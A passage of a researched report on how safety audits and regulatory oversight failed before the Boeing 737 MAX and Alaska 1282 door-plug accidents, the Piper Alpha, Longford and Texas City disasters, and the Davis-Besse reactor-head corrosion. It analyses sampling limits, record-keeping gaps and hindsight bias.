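The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered it repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

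DOT OIG concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process, so an auditor who checked only for compliance would have found nothing wrong. But the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. This was partly because of poor communication and partly because of the process itself, since the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover adding new technology to an existing model.

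The MAX was a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1967. Reviewers of a new version concentrate on what has changed. This saves a lot of work if they know which changes matter. The FAA relied on Boeing to tell it whether MCAS was one of them.

DOT OIG (2020) found that while the FAA was certifying the MAX, Boeing, the FAA and the inspector general were already identifying problems with the FAA's oversight that may have affected the certification, though none was specific to the MAX. The FAA agreed to all 14 recommendations in the 2021 report. DOT OIG lists two as still open, including one to update the rule on changed products so that it deals with new technology.

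Even the tests after the crashes were not fully independent. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests, run as part of recertifying the aircraft, of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

### Pressure on delegated staff

The 2021 report also concluded that the structure of Boeing's delegated unit did not ensure its members were adequately independent. According to HSToday, Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two FAA cases that alleged undue pressure on these employees or interference with them. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that production staff on the 737 MAX faced "relentless" schedule pressure. These allegations do not show how many delegated staff felt pressure or whether it changed any of their decisions.

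Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The act required the FAA to extend safety management systems to manufacturers, called for an expert panel to review Boeing's safety management, and allowed larger fines. In 2022, the FAA issued new procedures for dealing with interference. In 2024, DOT OIG found that the FAA had not made Boeing describe allegations of pressure in enough detail, and that changes to the FAA's review process had delayed resolving them.

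The FAA had meanwhile taken back some of the delegated work. It began issuing the airworthiness certificate for every 737 MAX itself in November 2019, and for every 787 in February 2022. In August 2023, FAA officials asked their superiors to let Boeing resume issuing certificates. They cited steady improvement in quality, but the Senate Commerce Committee notes that the FAA's own data showed quality getting worse. The managers also did not know that investigations into undue pressure were still under way. In October 2024 the FAA still had no criteria for deciding when to return the authority, so Boeing could not know what it had to do to regain it.

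Taking back this authority did not prevent the next accident. The FAA was certifying every 737 MAX, so it must have certified the one with the missing bolts. By then, interior panels covered the spot where the bolts belonged, and no record showed that anyone had removed them.

### Four bolts

On 5 January 2024, about six minutes after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 took off from Portland, Oregon, a door plug came off the side of the aircraft at 14,830 feet. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage when the opening isn't used for an emergency exit. The two seats nearest the hole were empty. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

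The aircraft was three months old. Investigators used messages, photographs, time cards and production records to work out what had happened to it at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. The table draws on the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

| September 2023 | What happened | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Boeing staff reported five faulty rivets beside the plug | A repair order for Spirit AeroSystems, which had supplied the fuselage |
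| 6th | A Boeing inspector found that the rivets had only a new coat of paint | Spirit's staff had signed for replacing them |
| 17th | Managers discussed opening the plug to reach the rivets | A note that somebody must write a removal record first |
| 18th | Somebody opened the plug, which meant taking out its four bolts | A message that a mechanic was opening the "door", but no removal record |
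| 19th | Spirit finished the rivets, and somebody closed the plug without the bolts | A photograph, sent that evening in a discussion about refitting the interior, in which no bolts are visible |
| 20th | Interior panels already covered the plug | An inspector's final signature |

The inspector who signed on the 20th checked that others had signed for each step of the rivet repair but did not look at the aircraft. Two weeks earlier, an inspector had looked at the aircraft and found that Spirit's paperwork was wrong. Looking again on the 20th might not have revealed the missing bolts, because the panels were in place by then.

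Only Boeing's door team was supposed to open or close a plug. The one member with real experience of doing so was on leave on both days, and nobody from the team was on duty when the plug was closed. None of the workers who gave statements or interviews said they knew who had opened or closed it.

Either of the plug's two lower bolts would have held it in place on its own, and so would the two upper bolts together. This redundancy only helps if the bolts fail independently. Here, somebody removed all four for the same job, and the next shift would have known to put them back only from the record, which was missing.

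### Why a sample of records would have looked perfect

A removal record lists the steps needed to restore a part that workers have disturbed and who must sign for each step. After the accident, Boeing searched its files for every 737 door plug that workers had opened or removed since 2018. It found 62 cases on 28 aircraft, all with a removal record.

An auditor who examined all 62 would have found no missing records, but the search could find only openings that somebody had documented. The calculation for a sample of 60 training records does not apply here, because undocumented openings are not in the files. To find one, the auditor would have to start elsewhere, such as with the order for the rivet repair, and ask how the mechanic had reached the rivets.

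Inspecting aircraft would probably not have helped either. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft of the version involved, the 737-9, until operators had checked the plugs, and all those inspected had their bolts. An auditor opening up one of the 171 at random would have had less than a 1% chance of choosing the accident aircraft.

Boeing and the FAA both knew that workers were removing parts without recording it, and had not managed to stop them. This is a more serious failure than missing the fault in this particular aircraft, for which it would be unreasonable to blame the FAA.

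### Sixteen findings and eleven revisions

Boeing's instruction on removing parts applied to all its commercial production lines. Problems with it had come up again and again:

- Between 2018 and 2023 the instruction featured in 16 regulatory compliance cases. Boeing disclosed nine of them and the FAA found the other seven.
- Boeing's internal auditors found unauthorised removals or related failures on several production lines from 2021 onwards.
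- Employees filed 35 internal reports about the instruction between January 2019 and April 2024.
- Boeing sent staff 12 alerts about it between 2020 and 2023. One, on 24 July 2023, reminded all employees to document removals, eight weeks before somebody opened the plug.

The cases looked different. In one, escape slides were badly rigged; in another, workers removed fire extinguisher lines without authorisation; in another, a wing panel came off in flight. An inspector handling the extinguisher lines would check that they were back in place and that Boeing had retrained the workers or clarified the instruction. The inspector could close the case once Boeing had done what it promised, without anyone having to show that workers across the company were now recording more of their removals.

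Closing the cases also made the instruction worse. Boeing substantially revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. One executive told investigators that whenever the company found people not following the instruction, it tried to clarify or add something. By 2023 the instruction was more than 50 pages long, linked to several others, and contained more exceptions than guidance on when workers needed a record. Each addition may have been sensible, but together they made it harder for mechanics to work out what to do.

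Sixteen cases in six years is not obviously a large number for a company of Boeing's size, even if they look like a pattern after the accident. Only eight came from the 737 line, or about one every nine months. The NTSB does not say how many cases there were for other Boeing instructions, so the number alone does not show that this instruction stood out.

But FAA inspectors knew before the accident that the instruction had a history of problems. In June 2023 Boeing began a formal risk assessment of removals, partly because of recurring trouble with the instruction. Boeing had not finished the assessment when the aircraft left the factory that autumn.

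### What the FAA's audits covered

The FAA audited Boeing far more often than its own rules required. DOT OIG counted more than 300 audits of Boeing's 737 and 787 plants and its suppliers in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, when the minimum was 54. At Renton, in the year ending September 2023, inspectors did one broad audit of the quality system and 75 narrower audits of particular products or processes. They recorded 68 alleged violations, none of which mentioned the instruction on removing parts.

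Final assembly of the 737 involves more than 2,400 processes. If each of the 75 narrower audits had covered a different one, getting through them all would have taken

2,400 ÷ 75 = 32 years.

Some audits may cover several processes, which would shorten the time needed to audit them all, but inspectors also return to the same ones. The FAA therefore has to choose well which processes to audit, and its inspectors mostly made that choice themselves. They picked from whatever work was under way on the factory floor, often in areas where they had worked before. They seldom audited outside the first shift on weekdays, so they probably would not have been there on the evening when someone closed the door plug.

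The FAA had a risk-rating tool to guide its planning, but it was little help in choosing what to inspect within a factory. Renton's size, the number of models it built and its reliance on suppliers were enough to keep it permanently in the highest risk category. The rating could justify more audits of Renton, but could not be used to single out parts removals for inspection. None of the inspectors the NTSB interviewed knew how the tool identified areas to focus on. At the 787 factory, Boeing had data on which areas and shifts produced the most rework, but inspectors did not ask for it when rating the risks there.

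The FAA's records made repeated problems hard to see:

- The audit database recorded which process an inspector had checked only if the inspector found a violation. Three violations could have come from three checks or from 300, so nobody could calculate a failure rate.
- Inspectors entered violations again in a separate system for managing corrections. DOT OIG found that this system could not show whether a violation was a repeat.
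- The FAA normally destroyed its compliance records five years after closing a case. The trouble with the instruction went back at least ten.

Better software would have helped, but somebody would still have had to decide which cases were the same problem. A database would have grouped the escape slides with the fire extinguisher lines if it had sorted cases by the instruction that workers had failed to follow, but not if it had sorted them by damaged part.

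### A safety management system the factory had not heard of

Finding patterns like this is one of the main purposes of a safety management system (SMS). Boeing agreed to create one in a 2015 settlement with the FAA, years before the federal rule applied to manufacturers. The FAA accepted the system in December 2020, and it began operating in June 2021.

The FAA's adviser to the programme thought Boeing had done well, and said the agency accepted the safety management system (SMS) because it contained the necessary processes and procedures. This is evidence that the system was "present", in EASA's terms, but it was barely operating on the 737 line, where Boeing had not finished introducing it and did not expect to until 2025. Investigators interviewed 15 people from the line, including managers and some Spirit contractors, and none could explain what an SMS was.

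No FAA inspector had audited the system, because it was voluntary and the agency had no guidance on overseeing voluntary systems. The inspectors interviewed had no training in SMS oversight either.

Boeing also changed its workforce without assessing the risk. It lost many experienced workers when it cut production after the MAX crashes and again during the pandemic. When it increased production in 2022, it hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing. A Boeing vice president estimated that the share of 737 employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from about 50% to 25 or 30% in a decade.

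This made the long instruction more dangerous. An experienced mechanic could often do the work without reading it, but a new one had to read it or ask a colleague. Door plugs were a particular problem because workers rarely opened them. From 2022 until the accident aircraft was built, the Renton factory produced at least 30 aircraft a month but has records of door plugs being opened on only six aircraft in total, or about one in 100, so most newcomers would never have seen it done.

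### What changed after the accident

Before the accident, the FAA had 23 inspectors and 11 engineers overseeing Boeing, with five of the inspectors assigned to the 737. Afterwards it put more inspectors in the factories, began hiring at least 15 more, and halted the planned expansion of 737 MAX production. A production limit gives the FAA leverage that an individual finding does not, because Boeing cannot get the limit lifted by correcting one fault.

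The FAA also completed a six-week audit of 737 production. It found problems in process control, parts handling and storage, and product control. Process control had already accounted for 33 of the 68 alleged violations at Renton the year before. This time the FAA made Boeing produce a plan for its whole quality system and had senior officials review progress every week. Boeing delivered the plan on 30 May 2024. According to the Department of Transportation, the FAA said that its increased oversight would continue and that the company's safety culture had to change.

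The expert panel required by the 2020 law had reported that February "a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and other members of the organization" on safety culture. It also found that employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation. The panel had studied the delegated unit rather than the factory floor, so the NTSB designed a survey that would include 737 production workers. The survey was due to start on 1 October 2024, but a strike began two weeks earlier. The investigators abandoned it because the answers would no longer have described conditions in the factory in 2023. Most of the production workers interviewed did not consider the pressure to meet deadlines excessive, but too few were interviewed to represent the whole workforce.

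DOT OIG reports that, after the accident, Boeing's chief financial officer admitted the company had long prioritised moving aircraft down the line over "getting it done right". Boeing revised the instruction again in June 2024, and now lets only employees with additional training start a removal record. It also bars aircraft from moving down the line with important work unfinished unless managers have assessed the risk and planned how to control it. Newly hired door workers must perform each task on a set list ten times under supervision. If the list includes opening a plug, they will need a mock-up to practise on, because the factory opens plugs too rarely.

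Boeing and the FAA also agreed on six measures of how well the factory is working, including staff proficiency, hours of rework and jobs left unfinished when an aircraft leaves the factory. These should help, because rework and late jobs lead workers to remove installed parts. But none of the six directly measures how often workers remove parts without a record. To learn that, Boeing would have to compare repair jobs with removal records, or inspect a sample of repairs before workers close up the area.

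The most reliable correction may be mechanical. Boeing and Spirit have designed devices that hold the door plug in place even without its bolts and stop workers from fitting the interior panels until the devices are engaged. The bolts will hang from cords when removed, so anyone can see they are loose. These changes don't depend on a mechanic writing a record or an auditor reading it, but they protect only the door plug. In May 2025, Boeing was still working on certification and expected to fit the devices to new aircraft in 2026.

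The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) quotes the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, as saying that the same deficiencies could just as easily have caused other manufacturing faults. The board asked the FAA to organise its audits and records so that inspectors can recognise recurring problems, and to retain compliance records for more than five years. It also asked Boeing to check whether its corrective actions work. The FAA had already promised the DOT OIG that it would improve its oversight, with target dates running to March 2028.

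## Satisfactory audits before explosions at oil, gas and chemical plants

Oil, gas and chemical companies audit their safety management systems much as airlines do, and some have had catastrophic explosions soon after a reassuring audit or inspection. These accidents are failures of process safety, which deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases rather than hazards such as slips and falls. Inquiries into the accidents at Piper Alpha, Longford and Texas City examined the audits as well as the equipment.

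### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, operated by Occidental Petroleum. On 6 July 1988 explosions and fires destroyed it and killed 167 men, two of them rescuers. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry.

Occidental controlled maintenance through permits to work. Each permit authorised one job and was supposed to prevent anyone from starting equipment that others had taken apart. That evening, two permits for the same pump were suspended. One was for a repair that nobody had begun. The other was for work on the pump's pressure relief valve, which workers had removed, leaving a loosely fitted cover over the opening. When the platform's other pump failed at about 9.45 pm, the night shift tried to start this one.

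The night shift knew about the repair but apparently not about the valve. The valve was about eight metres above the pump, and staff filed suspended permits in the safety office by trade, not by location (Macleod and Richardson, 2018, *Piper Alpha*). As little as 30 kilograms of leaking condensate, mostly propane, could have caused the first explosion. Most of the equipment is still on the seabed, so this account is only the explanation Cullen considered most likely.

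Such mistakes were common. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), which summarises Cullen's report, permits often lacked signatures or gas test results. Operations staff often closed permits without going to see whether the job was finished, and supervisors left permits on the control room desk when they should have handed them over in person. The inquiry heard that the procedure was "knowingly and flagrantly disregarded".

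Occidental's lead safety operator monitored the permit system and reported no problems. Managers, who never reviewed the system independently, took this to mean that all was well. But breaches were common and nobody was reporting them, so the absence of reported problems, like the overnight checks of Southwest's used aircraft, was little evidence of safety. Rae and Alexander, in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that gives people confidence it cannot justify.

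The managers also had evidence that the permits were not working. A rigger had died on the platform in September 1987, partly because of a permit failure, and Occidental had pleaded guilty in the resulting case. Early in 1988 a senior maintenance technician raised concerns about the permits in a meeting at corporate headquarters, but Occidental made no substantial improvement.

The auditors did better with the fire pumps. These could start automatically, but the crew switched them to manual when divers were in the water, because a diver near an intake could be sucked towards it. Divers worked so often that the pumps were on manual most of the time. A fire protection audit in 1983 recommended ending this practice, but the crew was still doing it five years later. On the night of the disaster, smoke and flames kept the men from reaching the pumps to start them.

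Divers were in real danger, and one had survived being sucked into a pipe a few years earlier. Other platforms protected their divers by switching to manual only when someone was working close to an intake, so Occidental could have followed the auditors' advice without giving up much protection.

Water from the sprinklers might not have saved the platform. In tests that May, about half the sprinkler heads were blocked in the module that later had the worst fires, and Occidental was behind schedule in replacing the pipework. Macleod and Richardson think water might have cooled the structure enough to delay or even prevent the rupture of the first gas pipeline. Nobody knows whether the first explosion had already broken the fire main.

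Government inspectors visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, the month before the disaster. Cullen took into account that they had only sampled the platform, but still called the inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety" (quoted in Vielvoye, 1990). The inspectors had missed faults that he thought were easy to find. An opposition politician told Parliament that the Department of Energy had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, or about 27 each. The energy secretary did not address that figure but said the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980 (Hansard, 1990).

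The auditors had found the problem with the fire pumps and said what to do about it, but the response failed. Nobody independent checked how people used the permits in practice, and the response to the death in 1987 failed as well. Cullen wanted operators to audit whether staff were following the safety management system, and the regulator to review those audits and carry out more of its own where necessary. The change was sensible, but it gave the operators' own audits a larger part in Britain's offshore regulation.

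### Longford

Esso Australia, a subsidiary of Exxon, processed gas at Longford in Victoria. On 25 September 1998, a heat exchanger in gas plant 1 broke open and the escaping gas ignited, killing two workers and injuring eight. Victoria lost its gas supply for about two weeks.

The pumps that circulated warm oil through the plant had stopped. Without the oil, the heat exchanger cooled to perhaps −48°C and its steel became brittle. When the operators restarted the flow of warm oil, the steel cracked. The Royal Commission into the accident noted that none of the staff gathered at the ice-covered equipment recognised the danger, although together they had more than 200 years of experience at Longford.

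Esso ran its plants under Exxon's Operations Integrity Management System, which had 11 elements and was widely admired in the industry. In March and April 1998, about six months before the explosion, an external team assessed how Esso was applying the system. The sociologist Hopkins (2003), in *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion*, writes that Exxon's audit gave Esso "a clean bill of health". Hopkins identifies two things the auditors missed.

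One problem the auditors missed was in the incident reporting system, which they had examined. Staff left out process upsets, meaning departures from normal operation that could endanger the plant, and did not even report shutdowns. In August 1998, after the auditors had left, the warm oil stopped flowing and ice formed on pipes that were normally too hot to touch, and nobody reported that either. The auditors could not have found this case, but they could have compared the control room's logs with the incident reports and asked why shutdowns in the logs were missing from the reports.

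The other omission was a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team works through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if, say, the flow stopped or the temperature fell. From the early 1990s Exxon's policy favoured doing one at every existing plant. Esso had studied gas plants 2 and 3, but kept deferring the study of plant 1 because of the cost. An auditor could have discovered this by asking for the reports on all three plants, without watching anyone work.

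The operating manual in plant 1's control room had similar gaps and fell short of Esso's own guidelines. It didn't explain what to do if the warm oil was lost, or how to shut the plant down or start it up, and it didn't give safe temperatures for the heat exchanger that broke.

The Royal Commission called Esso's management system repetitive, circular and impenetrable, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster*. In a conference paper on the findings, Clarke (2000) reports that the system had become an end in itself, so that people at Esso thought they were improving safety when they improved the system. An auditor who assesses only the system can also mistake a better system for better safety.

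Esso rejected much of this. Its own report found that procedures and training at Longford were effective overall and that the company had assessed 390 risk scenarios for its operations in the area, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon* (1999). Exxon did accept that a study might have identified the hazard. The number of scenarios is a weak defence because it does not show whether they included the loss of warm oil in plant 1.

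At Longford, the auditors missed problems in both the plant's records and its daily work. The standard they audited against was also weaker than it looked, because Exxon left safety to its subsidiaries and only encouraged them to do hazard studies. Esso could therefore postpone a study indefinitely.

### Texas City and Buncefield

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers and injured about 180 other people while staff were restarting a unit after maintenance. BP appointed an independent panel, led by the former US Secretary of State James Baker, to review process safety at all its US refineries.

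Allford's *The process safety audit* quotes the Baker Panel's main criticism of BP's audits, which was that they concentrated on whether BP complied with the law and had the management systems the law required. BP did not appear to use the audits to find out whether those systems were producing the safety performance it wanted, or how a refinery compared with the best in the industry. The panel recommended that BP set up an effective system for auditing process safety.

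BP's auditors therefore used too narrow a standard. They could confirm that a refinery had a start-up procedure without learning whether it worked. But the panel's criticism covers BP's US refineries in general, so it is weaker evidence about the unit that exploded than Hopkins's account is about gas plant 1.

That December a fuel depot at Buncefield, north of London, had what Allford describes as the largest fire in peacetime Europe. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that auditors there had checked whether a system was in place, but not how good it was or whether anyone used it. Those checks covered only "present" on the scale that aviation regulators use to grade safety management systems.

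Allford notes that auditors are also rarely present for start-ups and shutdowns, which are infrequent but carry a high risk. Before the explosions, workers were restarting a pump on Piper Alpha, the flow of warm oil at Longford and a whole unit at Texas City. If a unit starts up in two weeks of the year and auditors visit for one week chosen at random, they have only about a 4% chance (2 in 52) of seeing a start-up. They will mostly see the plant running steadily, when it is easiest to operate.

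One company in a survey that Allford reports sends auditors at 24 hours' notice. The short notice makes it harder to tidy up before they arrive, but they are no more likely to see a start-up unless the company schedules the audit to coincide with one.

### How a low injury rate can hide a dangerous plant

Esso measured safety by its rate of lost-time injuries, those serious enough to keep someone off work, and had cut that rate almost to zero. Hopkins argues that this success led the company to neglect the hazards that could destroy the plant.

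Suppose a plant has five lost-time injuries a year from falls, cuts and strains. It also has a 1-in-500 chance each year of an explosion like Longford's, which would kill or injure ten people. Managers then eliminate the everyday injuries, but save money on maintenance and engineering in ways that raise the chance of an explosion to 1 in 50. The expected number of people hurt each year is

before: 5 + 10 ÷ 500 = 5.02

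after: 0 + 10 ÷ 50 = 0.20.

The injury rate has fallen by 96%, but the plant is ten times as likely to explode. The figure of 0.20 explosions is a long-run average, and the managers have about an 82% chance of seeing no explosion in ten years. An auditor who took the injury rate as evidence that the management system was working would give the plant a very favourable report.

The injury rate is still a fair measure of everyday injuries, and preventing five of those a year is worthwhile. But people slip and fall for different reasons than heat exchangers break, so a company has to measure process safety separately, for example by counting leaks, unplanned shutdowns and overdue repairs to critical equipment.

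Hopkins describes two ways the emphasis on injuries contributed to the explosion. Staff thought the incident reporting system was for events that could cause ordinary workplace injuries, so they did not report it when the pipes iced over in August. Maintenance planners decided which repairs were critical to safety by asking whether a breakdown might cause slips, trips and falls. One valve did not seem urgent by that test, so they left it unrepaired for two weeks. Operators had to work a bypass valve by hand, and a mistake with it began the accident.

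The evidence for the second of these is disputed. The Royal Commission found that Esso's maintenance staffing and the way it set priorities had not caused or contributed to the explosion. The unreported icing is the better example because it was an earlier incident very similar to the accident.

The fire pumps on Piper Alpha illustrate a similar preference. Macleod and Richardson suggest that the crew could imagine a colleague being pulled into a pipe much more easily than a fire that threatened all 226 people on board. Auditors may share this bias. Two-thirds of the companies in Allford's survey, all of them large multinationals, covered process safety within general audits of safety, health and the environment. Combining the audits means fewer for each site, but the team then needs someone who understands how the process could explode, and that person needs enough time to look.

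### What investigators say audits should have done

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, read 44 major accident reports to see what investigators mean when they complain about poor audits. They looked for counterfactual statements, in which investigators describe something that did not happen but could have, such as an auditor noticing a missing study. From these they worked out how investigators think an audit ought to function, and then grouped the ways in which real audits fell short. They found nine failures, in four categories:

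- Audits did not help people understand the threats accurately, because they misjudged how important a threat was.
- Audits did not lead to timely action, and problems that people already knew about got worse.
- Audits did not help people manage problems effectively, and there was confusion about what the audits were for and what they covered.
- Audits did not focus enough on the threats. They neglected critical hazards, concentrated on paperwork at the expense of operations, or missed a threat while praising the organisation's performance.

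Hutchinson and colleagues call the last of these "failing silently", and Longford is a clear example. Failing silently is probably the most harmful failure on the list, because a good report gives managers a reason to stop looking for problems. The fire pumps on Piper Alpha and the 16 cases about removing parts at Boeing belong in the second category.

The list would help someone plan an audit, but it is less useful for judging how well audits work. It relies on investigators' opinions about what would have happened, and investigators have reasons to prefer some causes over others. Hopkins found this at the Longford inquiry. Esso blamed the operators. The insurers, who wanted to recover their losses, blamed Esso. The state government also blamed Esso and defended its own regulations. The commissioners had to consider whether Esso had broken the law, and concluded that the "real causes" were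 the inadequate training and procedures, which created legal liability. None of them emphasised Exxon's hands-off approach, partly because of the terms the government had set for the inquiry.

An audit failure can therefore be prominent in one report and absent from another because the investigators had different instructions, so counting how often each failure appears would partly measure what investigators were asked to look for.

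### Hindsight

Investigators also know that an explosion followed, which makes one missing study among thousands of documents obviously important. An auditor at Longford before the explosion would have seen a company with a respected management system, hardly any injuries and a plant that had been running since 1969. Dekker (2002) advises investigators to work out why people's decisions made sense to them at the time, instead of judging them for not doing what now seems right. This advice helps in understanding the auditors, but it does not excuse all their omissions, because Exxon's own policy favoured the study and checking for it did not require foresight.

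Even with hindsight, it is hard to say what a better audit would have changed. Hopkins treats something as a cause if the accident would not have happened without it. He accepts that such claims are generally only probable, but says that a HAZOP of gas plant 1 would "certainly" have prevented the operators' error. Several things would have had to follow from an auditor's finding. Esso would have had to carry out the study, the study team would have had to notice what cold could do to the steel, the company would have had to write a procedure and train people in it, and the operators would have had to remember it under pressure. If each of these four steps had an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all would succeed was

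0.8⁴ ≈ 41%.

The percentages are invented, and Hopkins may be right that a competent team would have been nearly certain to spot the hazard. But "certainly" is justified only if each link is very reliable.

Companies can also use this uncertainty to defend themselves. Union Carbide audited its pesticide plant at Bhopal, India, three times between 1979 and 1982. The 1982 audit found major safety concerns in the unit that released toxic gas in December 1984. The company says that it had addressed all of them well before the disaster, and that none of the recommendations would have made a difference. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2016) reports that others dispute this.

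### The plants that did not explode

Investigators study plants that exploded, so they see the audits that failed but rarely the ones that worked. When an auditor finds a hazard and the company removes it, there is no explosion to investigate.

Imagine 100 plants, each with a serious hidden fault. If nobody corrects the faults, one plant in ten will explode, so without audits there would be ten explosions. If good auditors find 80 of the faults and the companies correct them, 20 faulty plants remain and two explode. If poor auditors find only 20 of the faults, 80 faulty plants remain and eight explode. In both scenarios, investigators will discover that the auditors missed the fault at every plant that exploded.

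In both cases, every explosion came after an audit that failed to prevent it, although the good auditors prevented eight explosions and the poor ones prevented two. Accident reports alone cannot distinguish good auditors from poor ones, so three disasters, or even 44, do not show that audits are worthless.

The accident reports do show that a plant with a good audit result can still have a major uncontrolled hazard, and Longford alone is enough to prove this. The reports are also good evidence of how audits fail, because the inquiries could examine witnesses and documents in far more detail than a survey of many plants could. To find out how often audits fail, researchers also need to know about plants that stayed safe. Studies of corrective actions are better suited to this because they include companies that have not had a disaster.

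The same problem affects the faults themselves. Le Coze and Dupré, in *Is It Time, in the Process Industry, to Question the Limits*, quote the psychologist Nick Pidgeon's observation that the background conditions found before disasters "would apply to any modern organisation, successful or not". If most platforms had carelessly completed permits in 1988, the permits on Piper Alpha would not have helped anyone predict which platform would explode. Careless permits could still have been dangerous, just as smoking is dangerous even in a town where everyone smokes, but a researcher would need some platforms with good permits for comparison.

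The fire at Longford started in the only one of its three gas plants that had not had a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). But that plant was also the oldest, and three plants are too few to separate the effect of the study from the effect of age. A better test would give experienced auditors anonymised audit reports from plants that later had a major accident and from similar plants that did not, and ask them to pick out the dangerous plants. If they did no better than chance, companies would have reason to change what their auditors write down.

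Le Coze and Dupré report that in 2004, after reading an accident investigation, French officials asked why nobody did that kind of work before accidents. The main obstacle is that investigators know which pump and valve to examine, while an auditor would have to examine every part of the plant just as closely. A company can get some of the benefit by choosing a few of the worst accidents that could happen and examining each as an investigator would. At a gas plant, that could mean asking the night shift what they would do if the warm oil stopped flowing, finding the procedure they mention, and checking the logs for the last time the flow stopped.

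## Nuclear power: resident inspectors, peer review and the Davis-Besse reactor

Most auditors see a plant for a week or two, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors at every nuclear power plant all year, usually a senior resident inspector and at least one colleague. They have offices on site and read the plant's internal problem reports, so they can follow a night shift, a start-up or a repair that a visiting auditor would probably miss. Yet at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, acid ate through the steel lid of the reactor vessel over several years while the plant had resident inspectors and good ratings.

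### Public colours and confidential grades

Since April 2000 the NRC has rated plants through its reactor oversight process. The company that runs the plant reports performance indicators, such as how much cooling water leaks from the reactor system. Inspectors record findings, and the NRC grades each by its importance to safety. The NRC publishes a colour for each indicator and finding, from green (the least serious) through white and yellow to red. Every plant gets a baseline set of inspections, and the NRC adds more if a result is worse than green.

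The industry's own evaluations are confidential. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other plants watches people at work and grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. A poor grade is embarrassing, because the heads of the other utilities learn it, and expensive, because the utilities' mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded after the Chernobyl disaster, runs similar reviews internationally.

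A shift supervisor will probably say more to a visiting colleague if the answer cannot end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) notes that employees may tell outside reviewers things they have not told senior management. This is also a reason for evaluators embedded in AI companies to keep some of what they hear private. But confidentiality also means that people who live near a nuclear plant cannot read INPO's report on it. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's refusal to release its copies of INPO reports, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily.

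### A hole in the reactor lid

The cooling water at Davis-Besse contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction, and circulates at about 2,150 pounds per square inch. Control rods enter the reactor through nozzles in its lid, called the vessel head. If a nozzle cracks, water escapes, and the acid in it can corrode the head's carbon steel.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse reactor were repairing a cracked nozzle when it tipped sideways. The more than six inches of steel around it should have held it in place. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, acid had made a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches through the carbon steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed for the purpose, to hold back the water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and depended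 on its emergency systems. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, calls this the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

The NRC and the industry had considered this hazard in 1993. They concluded that routine inspections would reveal a leaking nozzle long before the head was in danger. But in tests that simulated a leak, boric acid solution corroded steel at about four inches a year. At that rate it would get through the head in

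6.63 ÷ 4 ≈ 1.7 years,

which is less than the two years between refuelling shutdowns, when staff could inspect it. Some people at the NRC knew of these tests, but most of the staff did not.

### Four signs of a leak

The corrosion probably began around 1996. The table summarises the main signs that the NRC task force found in the plant's records.

| Sign | What the plant's staff thought or did | What did not fit |
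|---|---|---|
| Boric acid on the head in 1996, 1998 and 2000, more and more of it red or brown | Blamed leaks from flanges above the head | They found no flange leaks in 1996 and only minor ones in 1998, and the colour meant rust |
| Boric acid clogging the air coolers | Cleaned them 28 times from November 1998, and blamed leaking relief valves | Eleven of the cleanings came after they had dealt with the valves in May 1999 |
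| Radiation monitor filters clogging, sometimes daily | Moved the sampling points and installed extra air filters | A laboratory found iron oxide and suggested a very small steam leak |
| Cooling water escaping from an unknown source | Noted that the rate was below the legal limit | It was still three to five times the earlier average after May 1999 |

Davis-Besse also had a recent warning about boric acid. In 1998, acid from a leaking valve dissolved one of the nuts holding the valve together and most of another. The company gave some of its staff an hour's training, including a test question on what red or brown deposits meant. Some of those staff worked on the vessel head in 2000 and did not recognise the same sign there.

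FirstEnergy, which owned the plant, said the problems "were all recognised, but no collective significance was recognised", as Nuclear Engineering International reported. To see how much collective significance can matter, suppose the chance of a leaking nozzle was initially 1%, and that three independent signs were each three times as likely to appear with a leak as without one. One sign would raise the chance to about 3%. All three would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the chance to about 21%, which is enough to justify a proper look.

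The signs were not fully independent in early 1999, because leaking relief valves could have explained several of them. The company dealt with the valves that May, but the signs continued, so the valves could no longer explain them. By the spring of 2000, the resident inspectors knew most of what they needed to work this out.

### How a good plant got less attention

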